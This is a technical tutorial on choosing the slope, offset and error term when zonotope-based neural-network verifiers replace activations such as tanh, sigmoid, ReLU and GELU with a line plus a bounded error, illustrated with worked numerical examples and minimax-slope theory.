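# Affine abstraction of tanh and other one-variable nonlinearities in neural-network verification: choosing the slope, offset and error term

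## Replacing an activation function by a line and a bounded error

Neural-network verification means proving statements about every output that a trained network can give on a set of inputs, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant to each (an affine map, x → Wx + b), then applies a fixed one-variable function, the activation, to every result. Common activations are tanh, an S-shaped curve with values in (−1, 1); the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has the same shape but values in (0, 1); and ReLU, which is max(0, x).

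Many verifiers treat the affine maps exactly and approximate only the activations. One way is to replace an activation function f(x), on the interval of values that can reach the neuron, with a line αx + β plus an error γε, where ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The triple (α, β, γ) is an affine abstraction of f. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing it well, because every neuron adds its own error and later layers carry these errors forward.

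### The verification task

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, define the task as showing that, for a network N, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs C, N(x) lies in C for every x in X. In the most studied case, local robustness, X is the set of images that differ from a given image by at most δ in each pixel, and C is the set of output vectors whose largest entry belongs to the right label. A proof then means that no perturbation up to that size changes the label. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, ask the same kind of question about networks that control a physical system, where X is a set of starting states and the property might be that an aircraft stays inside its flight envelope.

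Running the network on every member of X is infeasible even when X is finite. Gehr and colleagues take an image of a handwritten 8 and let each of its 84 bright pixels brighten by any amount up to the maximum. In 64-bit arithmetic, this gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images.

So the verifier works on whole sets. It encloses X in a shape that is easy to compute with, pushes the shape through the layers one at a time, and compares the resulting shape with C. The method is sound if no step excludes a value that the real network can produce. If the final shape fits inside C, the property holds. If part of it lies outside C, either the network violates the property or the shape is too big, and the verifier can't tell which. Complete verifiers can settle every case, but Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, note that the heavy computation their solvers need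 limits the size of network they can handle. For larger networks, how much a verifier can prove depends on how closely its shapes fit the values the network can produce.

### Why intervals lose too much

The simplest shape is a box, with one interval per quantity. Interval arithmetic adds, subtracts and multiplies these intervals so that the result always contains the true value, but the result can be too wide. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) gives the example of x − x with x in [2, 5]. Interval subtraction returns [2 − 5, 5 − 2] = [−3, 3], although the answer is always zero, because the subtraction rule does not take into account that both intervals describe the same number.

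A milder and more typical example is x(10 − x) for x in [4, 6], which Comba and Stolfi (1993) evaluate in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*. Both factors have the range [4, 6], so the interval product is [16, 36], while the true range is [24, 25]. The computed interval is twenty times as wide as the true range because interval multiplication doesn't account for one factor falling as the other rises. Narrowing the input does little to reduce this ratio, and in a long computation the overestimates from each step tend to multiply.

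A deep network is a long computation of this kind. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses a stack of random orthogonal maps (rotations, possibly with a reflection) with no activations. These maps preserve every distance, so the set never grows. But drawing a new box around it after each layer multiplies the width of the box by about √(2n/π), where n is the number of neurons per layer. For n = 100 that factor is about 8, so five layers inflate the box about 32,000-fold, whereas a single box drawn around the true final set would be only about 8 times as wide as the original. The example shows that affine layers alone can cause this inflation, even though they ought to be the easy part of the network, but trained networks are not random rotations.

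### Affine forms and zonotopes

Affine arithmetic repairs this by recording where each quantity's uncertainty comes from. It represents a quantity x by an affine form,

x̂ = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ

in which x₀ is the centre, the xᵢ are known coefficients and each noise symbol εᵢ is an unknown number in [−1, 1]. A quantity in [2, 5] becomes 3.5 + 1.5ε₁. Subtracting it from itself gives exactly zero, since the coefficients cancel. An unrelated quantity with the same range gets a symbol of its own, 3.5 + 1.5ε₂, and the difference 1.5ε₁ − 1.5ε₂ correctly ranges over [−3, 3].

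Two forms that share a symbol depend on each other, at least in part. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the example

x̂ = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄

ŷ = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄

The ranges of x and y, [11, 29] and [6, 14], form a rectangle of area 144. The pair (x, y) can reach only an eight-sided region of area 100 inside it, because ε₁ and ε₄ each change both coordinates. This region is a zonotope, the set of joint values that several affine forms take as their noise symbols range independently over [−1, 1]. In any dimension, a zonotope is a convex polytope, symmetric about its centre. Some authors write it as a centre vector c and a generator matrix G, with one row per quantity and one column per symbol.

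An affine layer introduces no error into this representation. Substituting the forms into Wx + b and collecting terms gives the new centre Wc + b and the new generator matrix WG, over the same symbols. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) state in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that the new zonotope is exact as a set and stays exact when some symbols are fixed at particular values, so the link between each output and the input that produced it is also preserved.

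A small case from Gehr and colleagues shows what this buys. They enclose the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) in the zonotope

(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃)

and ask whether y = 2x₁ − x₂ always stays at or above −2. The smallest box around the points is [0, 2] × [1, 3], which allows y to fall to −3, so the proof fails. The affine form for y is 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which cannot go below −2, and the proof succeeds.

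That last step used the rule for turning a form back into an interval. Take the form ẑ = z₀ + z₁ε₁ + … + zₙεₙ for the weighted sum that enters a neuron. The term zᵢεᵢ is largest when εᵢ is 1 or −1 with the same sign as zᵢ, and its value there is |zᵢ|; at the opposite end it is −|zᵢ|. The symbols vary independently, so all the terms can reach their extremes together, and

l = z₀ − (|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

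u = z₀ + (|z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

This [l, u] is the pre-activation interval, which provably contains the neuron's input. It is the smallest interval that contains every value of the form. In the first hidden layer, with a box of inputs, it is also the true range of the neuron's input. In deeper layers, the form already contains errors from earlier activations, so [l, u] is somewhat too wide, which makes the next activation harder to approximate.

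In its final check, the verifier tests whether label A scores higher than label B. It subtracts the affine form for B's output from the one for A's, so that shared symbols cancel, and the property is proved if the lower bound of the difference is above zero.

### The line and the error symbol

Activations break the pattern. If ẑ is an affine form, tanh(ẑ) is a curved function of the noise symbols, and no affine form equals it. The verifier therefore substitutes an affine form that comes close and adds a term to cover the gap:

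f(x) → αx + β + γε, for x in [l, u], with γ ≥ 0

Here ε is a new noise symbol, the error symbol. The substitution is sound if for every x in [l, u] some ε in [−1, 1] makes the two sides equal, or, put as an inequality,

|f(x) − αx − β| ≤ γ for every x in [l, u]

Inserting the form for the neuron's input gives the form for its output:

ŷ = (αz₀ + β) + αz₁ε₁ + … + αzₙεₙ + γε

The old noise symbols remain, each scaled by α, which preserves the output's dependence on the network's inputs. Giving each symbol a free coefficient instead of αzᵢ would gain little for a function of one variable. Comba and Stolfi note that, for the square root, the affine approximation with the smallest maximum error already has the form αx̂ + β, which reduces a problem in n variables to fitting a line to a curve.

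The line αx + β and the error bound γ define a parallelogram over [l, u]. Its top and bottom edges are the line shifted up and down by γ, and its other two sides are vertical segments at x = l and x = u. These sides have length 2γ and are u − l apart, so the area is 2γ(u − l). The abstraction is sound exactly when the graph of f over [l, u] stays inside the parallelogram. With α = 0 the parallelogram is a rectangle, as in interval arithmetic, and tilting it to follow the curve allows a smaller γ.

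Many triples are sound for the same neuron, and some are needlessly loose. Athavale and colleagues consider a small ReLU network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so its ReLU acts as the identity and needs no error symbol. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so its ReLU does need one. Athavale and colleagues use α = β = γ = 0.5 for it and bound the output by [0, 3]. The formula of Singh and colleagues keeps α = 0.5 but gives β = γ = 0.25, which tightens the bound to [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2]. Both proofs are valid, and the remaining excess comes from the error term. Computing the smallest β and γ for a given slope is a separate problem from choosing the slope.

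### Origins

The method comes from affine arithmetic, which Comba and Stolfi introduced in 1993 for computer graphics to get tighter bounds for ray tracing and for building spatial models of curved surfaces. Gehr and colleagues brought zonotopes to neural networks in 2018 with the analyser AI2, which proved robustness properties of ReLU networks with up to 53,000 neurons. For each ReLU, AI2 cut the zonotope at zero, treated the two parts separately and joined the results into one zonotope, rather than replacing the ReLU with a single line.

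Later the same year, Singh and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, called that procedure slow and imprecise. Their verifier DeepZ replaced it with one line and one error symbol per neuron, and extended the method to sigmoid and tanh. On a ReLU network with 88,500 hidden units, trained to be easy to certify, DeepZ proved 97% of the robustness properties for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, taking 133 seconds on average.

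Trapiello and colleagues applied the idea to feedback loops, where a network reads the state of a system and its output changes that state. They call their affine forms symbolic zonotopes, because each column of the generator matrix keeps the label of its noise symbol from one time step to the next. In their small example, the next state is sin(x) − u + 0.1w, with state x in [0, 1], network output u and disturbance w. To two decimals, the sine becomes 0.45 + 0.42ε₁ + 0.03ε₄ and the network's output becomes 0.1 + 0.2ε₁ − 0.1ε₂. Both contain ε₁, the uncertainty in x, so their ε₁ terms partly cancel in the subtraction, leaving 0.22ε₁. The next state then lies in [−0.10, 0.80]. Using only intervals for the sine and the network would give [−0.5, 1.2], which is nearly twice as wide after one step.

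Recent papers still use zonotopes. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies them to networks with rounded weights. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) propagate a zonotope of possible states through a tanh network that helps steer a simulated quadrotor with a hanging load through a gate. The quadrotor passed cleanly in all five runs when they checked safety over the whole zonotope, and in one of five when they checked only the estimated state. Five runs is a small sample, and their motion model's error was too large for the formal guarantee to carry over to the physical system.

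### One tanh neuron from input to output

Take a neuron with two inputs, each anywhere in [−1, 1], weights 1 and 0.5, and bias 0.5. The input forms are x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so the weighted sum is

ẑ = 0.5 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

The absolute coefficients add up to 1.5, which gives l = 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 and u = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.

On [−1, 2] the triple α = 0.6, β = −0.025, γ = 0.211 is sound for tanh. The margin is smallest at x = 2, where the line has value 1.175, the parallelogram covers 0.964 to 1.386, and tanh(2) is 0.96403. At x = −1 the parallelogram covers −0.836 to −0.414, and tanh(−1) is −0.762. The curve is farthest above the line near x = 0.75, by about 0.210, which is also just within γ. The parallelogram's area is 2 × 0.211 × 3, or about 1.27, compared with 5.18 for the upright rectangle around the same piece of curve.

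Substituting ẑ into the line and adding the error symbol ε₃ gives the output form

â = 0.275 + 0.6ε₁ + 0.3ε₂ + 0.211ε₃

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes a − 0.6x₁, which can happen in networks with skip connections, links that carry a value past a layer unchanged. The ε₁ terms cancel and leave 0.275 + 0.3ε₂ + 0.211ε₃, which has the range [−0.236, 0.786]. The true range is about [−0.185, 0.785]. Interval arithmetic, starting from the exact range of tanh, would give [−1.362, 1.564]. This example favors the method because the weight −0.6 matches the slope exactly, but a weight of −0.5 would still cancel most of the ε₁ term.

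The error symbol has to be new. If the verifier reused ε₂ to save a column, the output form would be 0.275 + 0.6ε₁ + 0.511ε₂. Its range would be the same as before, which makes the mistake easy to miss. But the form would now imply that a − 0.6x₁ − 0.511x₂ equals exactly 0.275 for every input, and at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 the real value is tanh(1) − 0.511, about 0.251. The verifier could then use this false equation to prove other false statements. As Stolfi and de Figueiredo put it, at every stage of the computation a single assignment of values to the noise symbols must make all the affine forms correct at once. Only a symbol that occurs in no other form can take whatever value the gap at this neuron requires.

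The value of z determines ε₃, which equals (tanh(z) − 0.6z + 0.025)/0.211. The affine form omits this equation, so ε₃ becomes an independent unknown in every later layer. If two neurons with identical weights both compute tanh(z), each gets its own error symbol, and the computed range of their difference is [−0.422, 0.422] instead of zero. This is the x − x problem again, though the range is about a quarter as wide as the one intervals would give (±1.726). The extra symbols also increase computing time. A ReLU whose input interval lies entirely on one side of zero is linear there and adds no symbol, but tanh is not linear on any interval, so every tanh neuron with l < u adds one. Trapiello and colleagues limit the number of symbols by merging the least important ones into a single new one, which is sound but discards further dependencies.

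The lost equation also explains why the output form has the range 0.275 ± 1.111, or [−0.836, 1.386], although tanh never reaches 1. The form reaches 1.386 when z = 2 and ε₃ = 1, but the true value of ε₃ at z = 2 is almost exactly −1. A verifier can store the correct range [−0.762, 0.964] as a separate interval, but it cannot build that range into the form while keeping this slope, because cutting the corners off the parallelogram generally leaves a shape that is not a zonotope.

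## Finding the offset and error once the slope is fixed

In the worked example above, the tanh neuron had α = 0.6, β = −0.025 and γ = 0.211. Only the slope was a free choice. With α fixed at 0.6, exactly one β gives the smallest γ that keeps the abstraction sound on [−1, 2]. A short calculation finds both β and γ for any slope.

### The rule

Write r(x) = f(x) − αx for the residual, the part of the function that remains after subtracting the sloped part of the line. In terms of r, the soundness condition becomes

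|r(x) − β| ≤ γ for every x in [l, u]

so the graph of r has to fit inside a horizontal band with its centre at height β and its edges γ above and below. If M is the largest value of r on [l, u] and m the smallest, the narrowest such band runs from m to M:

β = (M + m)/2

γ = (M − m)/2

This is sound because every r(x) lies between m and M, which are both exactly γ away from β. No smaller error works for the same slope. Suppose another pair β′, γ′ is sound. Then M − β′ ≤ γ′ at the point where r reaches M, and β′ − m ≤ γ′ at the point where r reaches m. Adding the two inequalities gives M − m ≤ 2γ′, so γ′ ≥ γ. If γ′ = γ, both inequalities must be equalities, so β′ = β. A verifier that uses some other offset β′ needs an error of γ + |β′ − β|.

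For tanh on [−1, 2] with slope 0.6, M is 0.18516 and m is −0.23597, so β = −0.02541 and γ = 0.21056. The worked example rounded β to −0.025, a shift of 0.0004, and the rounded γ of 0.211 is just large enough to cover that shift.

The rule also explains why the formula of Singh and colleagues gave a tighter bound than the triple used by Athavale and colleagues in the earlier ReLU example. On [−1, 1] with α = 0.5, the residual of ReLU is |x|/2, which ranges from 0 to 0.5, so β = γ = 0.25 is the best possible choice. The looser triple allows the residual to reach 1, twice its actual maximum.

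Papers differ mostly in notation here. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) start from any line with the chosen slope and find the lowest and highest values of f minus that line. They add half the sum of these two errors to the line's offset and use half their difference as the coefficient of the error symbol. Raising the line lowers both errors equally, so its original offset cancels out and they set it to zero. Wu and colleagues use the same construction in the tanh layers of their quadrotor controller.

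At slope zero, the interval-arithmetic case, M and m are the largest and smallest values of f. Rump and Kashiwagi note in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* that even these are usually hard to find unless f has a helpful property, such as being monotonic.

### Which points to check

Sampling the residual at many points is not enough to find M and m, because the samples can all miss the peak, which would make the band too narrow to be sound.

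For a differentiable activation, r can reach its maximum and minimum on [l, u] only at the endpoints or at stationary points, where r′(x) = f′(x) − α = 0. Both extremes exist because r is continuous on a closed interval. At an extreme strictly between l and u, the derivative must be zero, since otherwise r would be larger just to one side and smaller just to the other. If there are finitely many stationary points and a formula gives them, evaluating r at those points and at both endpoints gives M and m exactly.

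Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) base their method SLiR on this in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*. SLiR is for verifiers that use linear relaxations, where the upper line needs M at its own slope and the lower line needs m at another. An affine abstraction needs both M and m at the same slope, but the calculation is otherwise identical.

If the function has kinks, the list of points to check must include them. ReLU, for example, has no derivative at 0, so 0 must be checked whenever it lies in [l, u]. For any continuous piecewise-linear function, checking the breakpoints and the endpoints is enough. If α equals the slope of one piece, every point on that piece is stationary, but r is constant there, so checking either end of the piece is enough.

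Omitting a stationary point inside [l, u] from the list can make the abstraction unsound, whereas including one from outside the interval can only widen the band. For tanh on [−1, 2] with α = 0.3, the stationary points are ±1.210, and −1.210 is outside the interval. Including it would give γ = 0.474 instead of 0.468.

For sine, the residual has infinitely many stationary points, at ±arccos(α) plus any multiple of 2π, and a wide interval can contain many of them. Kern and colleagues show that checking two of them is enough for any non-zero slope α between −1 and 1. When α is positive, moving one period to the right leaves sin(x) unchanged and lowers the residual by 2πα. The leftmost local maximum in the interval is therefore the highest, and the rightmost local minimum is the lowest. For negative α, the order reverses.

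### Stationary points of tanh and sigmoid

The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x). Setting it equal to α gives tanh(x) = ±√(1 − α), and so

x = ±artanh(√(1 − α)), for 0 < α ≤ 1

where artanh is the inverse of tanh, artanh(s) = ½ ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)). The positive point is a local maximum of the residual and the negative one a local minimum. Since tanh(x) is already known to be s = √(1 − α) at the positive point, the residual there is s − α·artanh(s), and at the negative point it is minus that. For α ≤ 0 the residual only rises and for α ≥ 1 it only falls, so the endpoints settle the matter.

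Kern and colleagues print arctan in this formula in their main text, although the derivation in their appendix correctly uses artanh. Anyone who copies the misprint gets an unsound verifier. At α = 0.6, arctan gives 0.564 instead of 0.745. The residual at 0.564 is only 0.173, so M is too small and the curve rises up to 0.013 above the top edge of the parallelogram.

For the sigmoid σ, the derivative is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which never exceeds ¼. Koller and colleagues use the identity σ(x) = ½(1 + tanh(x/2)) to carry over the tanh result:

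x = ±2 artanh(√(1 − 4α)), for 0 < α ≤ ¼

Kern and colleagues instead solve s(1 − s) = α for the sigmoid's value, which gives s = ½ ± √(¼ − α), and then invert the sigmoid to find x. In *PaRoT*, a framework for training robust networks, Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020) set Y = e⁻ˣ and solve the quadratic α + (2α − 1)Y + αY² = 0. Both methods give the same points as the formula of Koller and colleagues. At α = 0.2, for instance, the quadratic becomes Y² − 3Y + 1 = 0, with roots 2.618 and 0.382, and x = −ln Y gives ±0.962.

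### The secant slope and the sine example

Trapiello and colleagues state the rule, as their Lemma 3, for one particular slope and any function with a continuous derivative on [l, u]. They take the secant slope,

α = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l)

and list the stationary points δ₁, …, δₙ of the residual in [l, u]. Among these points and u, they pick x̄, where the residual is largest, and x̲, where it is smallest. Then

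β = (f(x̲) + f(x̄) − α(x̲ + x̄))/2

γ = (f(x̄) − f(x̲) − α(x̄ − x̲))/2

which are (M + m)/2 and (M − m)/2 written out. The lemma omits l from the list because the residual has the same value at both ends. Indeed r(u) − r(l) = f(u) − f(l) − α(u − l), and the secant slope makes this zero. Their proof goes a little too far and gives both end values as zero. In general they are only equal, with the common value (u·f(l) − l·f(u))/(u − l), which is the height at which the chord crosses the vertical axis. The lemma is still correct, because the rest of the proof doesn't need the value to be zero.

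In their feedback-loop example, the function is sin(x) on [0, 1]. The secant slope is sin(1) = 0.8415. A stationary point must satisfy cos(x) = sin(1), and the only one in the interval is x = π/2 − 1 = 0.5708. The residual there is cos(1) − 0.8415 × 0.5708 = 0.0600. At x = 1 it is zero, and here the chord does pass through the origin. So M = 0.0600, m = 0, and both β and γ are 0.0300. Substituting x = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ gives

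0.4507 + 0.4207ε₁ + 0.0300ε₄

which agrees with the two-decimal form quoted earlier. Taken literally, though, the rounded coefficients are not quite sound. Near x = 0.57 their upper edge runs about 0.0008 below the sine curve. Two decimals are fine for a worked example, but a verifier has to enlarge γ to cover its own rounding.

Checking a single endpoint is safe only with the secant slope. For tanh on [−1, 2] with α = 0.6, the residual is −0.162 at the left end and −0.236 at the right. A verifier that skipped the right end would find m = −0.185 at the negative stationary point and set β = 0 and γ = 0.185. At x = 2, the lower edge of its parallelogram would be at 1.015, above the true value of 0.964.

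Sometimes the secant slope makes it unnecessary to check the endpoints. Rump and Kashiwagi prove this for functions that change between convex and concave at most once in the interval, provided the residual has two stationary points there. For an S-shaped curve such as tanh, the residual falls from l to its minimum m, rises to its maximum M and falls again to u. Its value is therefore at least m at l and at most M at u, and since the secant slope makes these two values equal, both lie between m and M. On [−1, 2] the secant slope of tanh is 0.5752 and the stationary points are ±0.778, with residuals ±0.204. By symmetry β is zero, and γ is 0.204, slightly smaller than the 0.211 for slope 0.6.

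### How the error depends on the slope

Repeating the calculation for tanh on [−1, 2] with several slopes gives these values:

| α | Stationary points in [−1, 2] | M | m | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.964 | −0.762 | 0.101 | 0.863 |
| 0.3 | 1.210 | 0.474 | −0.462 | 0.006 | 0.468 |
| 0.5 | ±0.881 | 0.266 | −0.266 | 0 | 0.266 |
| 0.6 | ±0.745 | 0.185 | −0.236 | −0.025 | 0.211 |
| 0.8 | ±0.481 | 0.062 | −0.636 | −0.287 | 0.349 |
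| 1 | 0 | 0.238 | −1.036 | −0.399 | 0.637 |

As the slope α increases, the error γ falls to a minimum and then rises. It cannot dip a second time, because γ is a convex function of α for every continuous activation, even a nonconvex one.

For each fixed x in [l, u], f(x) − αx is a straight line as a function of α. M(α) is the maximum of these lines, and the maximum of any family of straight lines is convex. Likewise, m(α) is their minimum, so it is concave and −m(α) is convex. Therefore γ = (M − m)/2 is convex, because it is half the sum of two convex functions.

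As a result, any slope at which γ has a local minimum gives the smallest error overall, so a simple numerical search cannot get stuck at a worse one. Two computed values of γ also give an upper bound on γ at every slope between them. For example, γ at 0.3 can be at most the average of its values in the rows for 0 and 0.6, which is 0.537, and it is actually 0.468.

The locations of the residual's maximum and minimum also show which way to move the slope. If r has a unique maximum at x̄ and a unique minimum at x̲, then increasing α changes M at the rate −x̄ and m at the rate −x̲, so γ changes at the rate (x̲ − x̄)/2. At α = 0.5 this rate is (−0.881 − 0.881)/2 = −0.881, so a steeper line reduces γ. At α = 0.6 the minimum has moved to the right endpoint and the rate is (2 − 0.745)/2 = 0.627, so the slope that minimizes γ lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Koller and colleagues use the same derivative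 when they train networks through these abstractions, since training has to account for how each error term changes with the slope.

### Functions without a formula for the stationary points

Many newer networks use activations for which f′(x) = α has no closed-form solution, such as Swish, x·σ(x); GELU, x·Φ(x), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function; and Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)). A verifier can still find guaranteed bounds on M and m for one slope by numerical search. But SLiR tunes its slopes by gradient descent, and each new slope needs new bounds. One image network in Kern and colleagues' tests has 2,608 hidden neurons, and they run 40 tuning steps per image, so a new search for every neuron at every step would take more than 100,000 searches per image.

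SLiR avoids this by searching once, before the tuning starts, and storing the result as two piecewise-linear functions, one above the activation and one below it. These envelopes don't depend on α, so SLiR can reuse them for every later slope.

SLiR first builds an approximation that carries no guarantee. For each layer, it takes the smallest interval that contains the pre-activation intervals of all the layer's neurons. Starting from the left end, it draws a chord of the activation and keeps doubling the chord's length until the gap between chord and curve exceeds a tolerance, 10⁻⁴ in the experiments. A root-finder then locates the length at which the gap equals the tolerance, and SLiR places a breakpoint there and starts the next chord. Near zero, where Swish has a second derivative of about 0.5, this gives chords about 0.04 long. The numerical optimiser and root-finder can be slightly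 wrong, but this doesn't affect soundness because the next step corrects for their errors.

That step moves each chord up until it provably lies above the curve, and moves a copy down until it provably lies below. For a chord of slope k, this requires a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum of f(x) − kx over the segment and a guaranteed lower bound on its minimum. SLiR computes both with Piyavskii's method, which needs only a Lipschitz constant, meaning a number L such that f never changes by more than L times the change in x.

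Piyavskii's method bounds the minimum of g(x) = f(x) − kx by evaluating g at a few points. Between two neighbouring points, g can't fall faster than its Lipschitz constant allows, so it stays above a V formed by a straight line descending from each point. The bottom of the lowest V is a guaranteed lower bound. The method then evaluates g at that position, replaces the V with two shallower ones, and repeats. SLiR starts with 100 points and stops when the lowest V is within 10⁻⁴ of the function, or after 1,000 rounds. Stopping early gives a looser bound that is still sound. Applying the same method to −g bounds the maximum.

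Kern and colleagues make the V's shallower by bounding the function before subtracting kx and by using a Lipschitz constant specific to the segment. The effect is easy to see for Swish on [0, 1], a deliberately long segment where the chord has slope 0.731. Here g is zero at both ends and its true minimum is −0.054. Swish has the Lipschitz constant 1.1 over the whole real line, so the textbook method gives g the constant 1.1 + 0.731 = 1.831, and the first V reaches down to −0.916. But the chord's slope is known exactly, so the bound doesn't need to allow for either sign. Bounding Swish first and subtracting kx afterwards gives one line that falls at 1.831 from the left end and another that falls at only 0.369 from the right, and they meet at −0.307. Using a Lipschitz constant that holds just on [0, 1], about 0.928, raises the lowest point further, to −0.176. The lowest point of these tilted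 lines can also be at an end of the segment, so SLiR checks the end values too.

We still need the Lipschitz constants, and *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) gives a simple way to get them for GELU.

GELU is concave below −√2, convex between −√2 and √2, and concave above √2. Its derivative therefore falls, rises and falls again, so on any interval the derivative takes its largest and smallest values at the interval's ends or at ±√2. Evaluating the derivative at no more than four points gives a valid constant for that interval. Over the whole real line, the derivative peaks at √2, where it is about 1.129.

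After the shifts, neighbouring segments usually don't meet, so each envelope has small jumps at the breakpoints. These jumps don't affect soundness, which only requires the upper envelope to be above the curve and the lower one below it at every x.

SLiR can now bound the residual for a particular neuron and slope with simple arithmetic. It keeps the segments that overlap the neuron's interval [l, u] and trims the outer two to fit. On a segment where the upper envelope is kx + b, the envelope minus αx is the line (k − α)x + b, which is largest at the right end if k > α and at the left end otherwise. The largest of these values over all segments is an upper bound on M, and the lower envelope gives a lower bound on m in the same way. Putting the two bounds into the formulas for β and γ gives a sound abstraction. Its γ exceeds the smallest possible one by at most the largest gap between envelope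 and curve, which is a few times 10⁻⁴ if every search reached its tolerance.

The number of guaranteed searches now depends on how many segments the activation needs, regardless of how many neurons and slopes use them. Each new slope still requires a pass over the segments, which is slower than evaluating four points. On a tanh network, where both the envelopes and the exact stationary points can be used, Kern and colleagues proved the same 21 properties with each, but the envelopes took 11,364 seconds and the stationary points took 4,953.

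## The slope that makes the error term smallest

For tanh on [−1, 2], the slope with the smallest γ lies between 0.5 and 0.6. It is called the minimax slope, or Chebyshev slope, because it solves the problem

minimize, over α and β, the largest value of |f(x) − αx − β| on [l, u]

The rule β = (M + m)/2 gives the best β for each slope α, so only α remains to be found. On a fixed interval, the parallelogram's area is proportional to the error term γ, so the slope that minimizes γ also minimizes the area.

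Minimizing γ at each neuron is a heuristic, because a smaller error at one neuron doesn't guarantee a tighter bound on the network's output. Trapiello and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, and so does *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021), which uses zonotopes to bound how fast the output of an image-generating network can change with its input. But the problem for a single neuron has an exact solution, and finding it takes little computation for most activations.

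### The alternation criterion

A line is optimal exactly when its error f(x) − αx − β reaches its largest absolute value at three points x₁ < x₂ < x₃ in [l, u], with alternating signs. The curve is then γ above the line at x₁, γ below it at x₂ and γ above it at x₃, or the reverse. This is the straight-line case of a theorem of Chebyshev. Rump and Kashiwagi cite the theorem for polynomials of degree n, which need n + 2 such points.

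To see that three such points are enough, suppose the errors at x₁, x₂ and x₃ are γ, −γ and γ, and take any other line whose error never exceeds γ. At x₁ and x₃ the curve is γ above the original line, so the other line must be at least as high as the original there. At x₂ the curve is γ below the original line, so the other line must be at least as low. The other line's height minus the original's is itself a straight-line function, so its value at x₂ is a weighted average of its values at x₁ and x₃. Since it is ≤ 0 at x₂ and ≥ 0 at the other two points, all three values must be zero, and the two lines are the same. Hence the optimal line is also unique.

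Conversely, suppose no three points alternate. Then the points where the residual reaches its maximum all lie to the right of those where it reaches its minimum, or all to the left. If they lie to the right, a slightly steeper line lowers M by more than it lowers m, which shrinks γ. If they lie to the left, a slightly shallower line also shrinks γ, so in both cases the original line was not optimal.

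The same argument limits how far a given line can be from optimal. If the line's errors at three ordered points alternate in sign, no line can have a γ below the smallest of the three magnitudes. With the secant slope on [−1, 2], the errors are −0.204 at −0.778, 0.204 at 0.778 and −0.186 at 2, so the smallest possible γ is between 0.186 and 0.204.

### Convex and concave functions

If f is convex on [l, u], the secant slope α is optimal. The residual is also convex, and the secant slope gives it the same value at l and u, so it reaches its maximum at both ends. Its minimum lies between them, at a point ξ where f′(ξ) = α if f is differentiable. The errors at l, ξ and u therefore alternate in sign. If f is concave, all the signs reverse.

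Geometrically, 2γ is the vertical distance between the chord and the tangent parallel to it, and the best line runs midway between them.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate this with √x on [0.25, 1.75]. The secant slope is 0.5486, and the tangent with that slope touches the curve at x = 0.831. This gives β = 0.4093 and γ = 0.0464, which they print as 0.0466. They also show a sound but looser choice, 0.5x + 0.4 with an error of 0.15. The slope accounts for little of that looseness, since slope 0.5 with its best offset has an error of only 0.0625.

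Sine is also concave on [0, 1], so the error of 0.0300 in the earlier example is the smallest any line can achieve. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2, so the secant slope is optimal on every interval inside that range.

ReLU is convex everywhere, and on an interval with l < 0 < u its secant slope is

α = u/(u − l)

The residual is zero at the kink and −αl = −lu/(u − l) at both ends. With M = −lu/(u − l) and m = 0, the rule gives

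β = γ = −lu/(2(u − l))

For ReLU, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) gives the same expressions as DeepZ's formula, so DeepZ's slope makes the error term as small as possible. On [−1, 2], that slope is 2/3 and gives an error of 1/3, while a slope of 0.5 gives an error of 1/2.

The formula extends to related functions, because adding a straight line to f adds that line's slope to the best slope and does not change γ. Since |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x, its best slope is 2u/(u − l) − 1 = (u + l)/(u − l), and its error is −lu/(u − l), twice that of ReLU. Jordan and Dimakis derive the same two expressions directly.

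### Why the secant slope is not optimal for tanh

Tanh is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right, so the secant slope is optimal on any interval that doesn't cross zero. The proof above doesn't apply to intervals that cross zero.

On [−1, 1], the secant slope is tanh(1) = 0.7616, and the residual is zero at both ends. In between, it falls to −0.0817 at x = −0.534 and rises to 0.0817 at x = 0.534. The error is largest at only two points, so the secant does not meet the criterion. The maximum is to the right of the minimum, so a steeper line would have a smaller error.

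Rump and Kashiwagi point out that, for functions whose curvature changes sign once, the secant slope is optimal if the residual has one stationary point but generally not if it has two. They illustrate the second case with erf, an S-shaped function from statistics, on [−1.3, 1.5]. On this interval, the secant slope of 0.679 gives an error of 0.203, while the best slope, 0.748, gives an error of 0.156.

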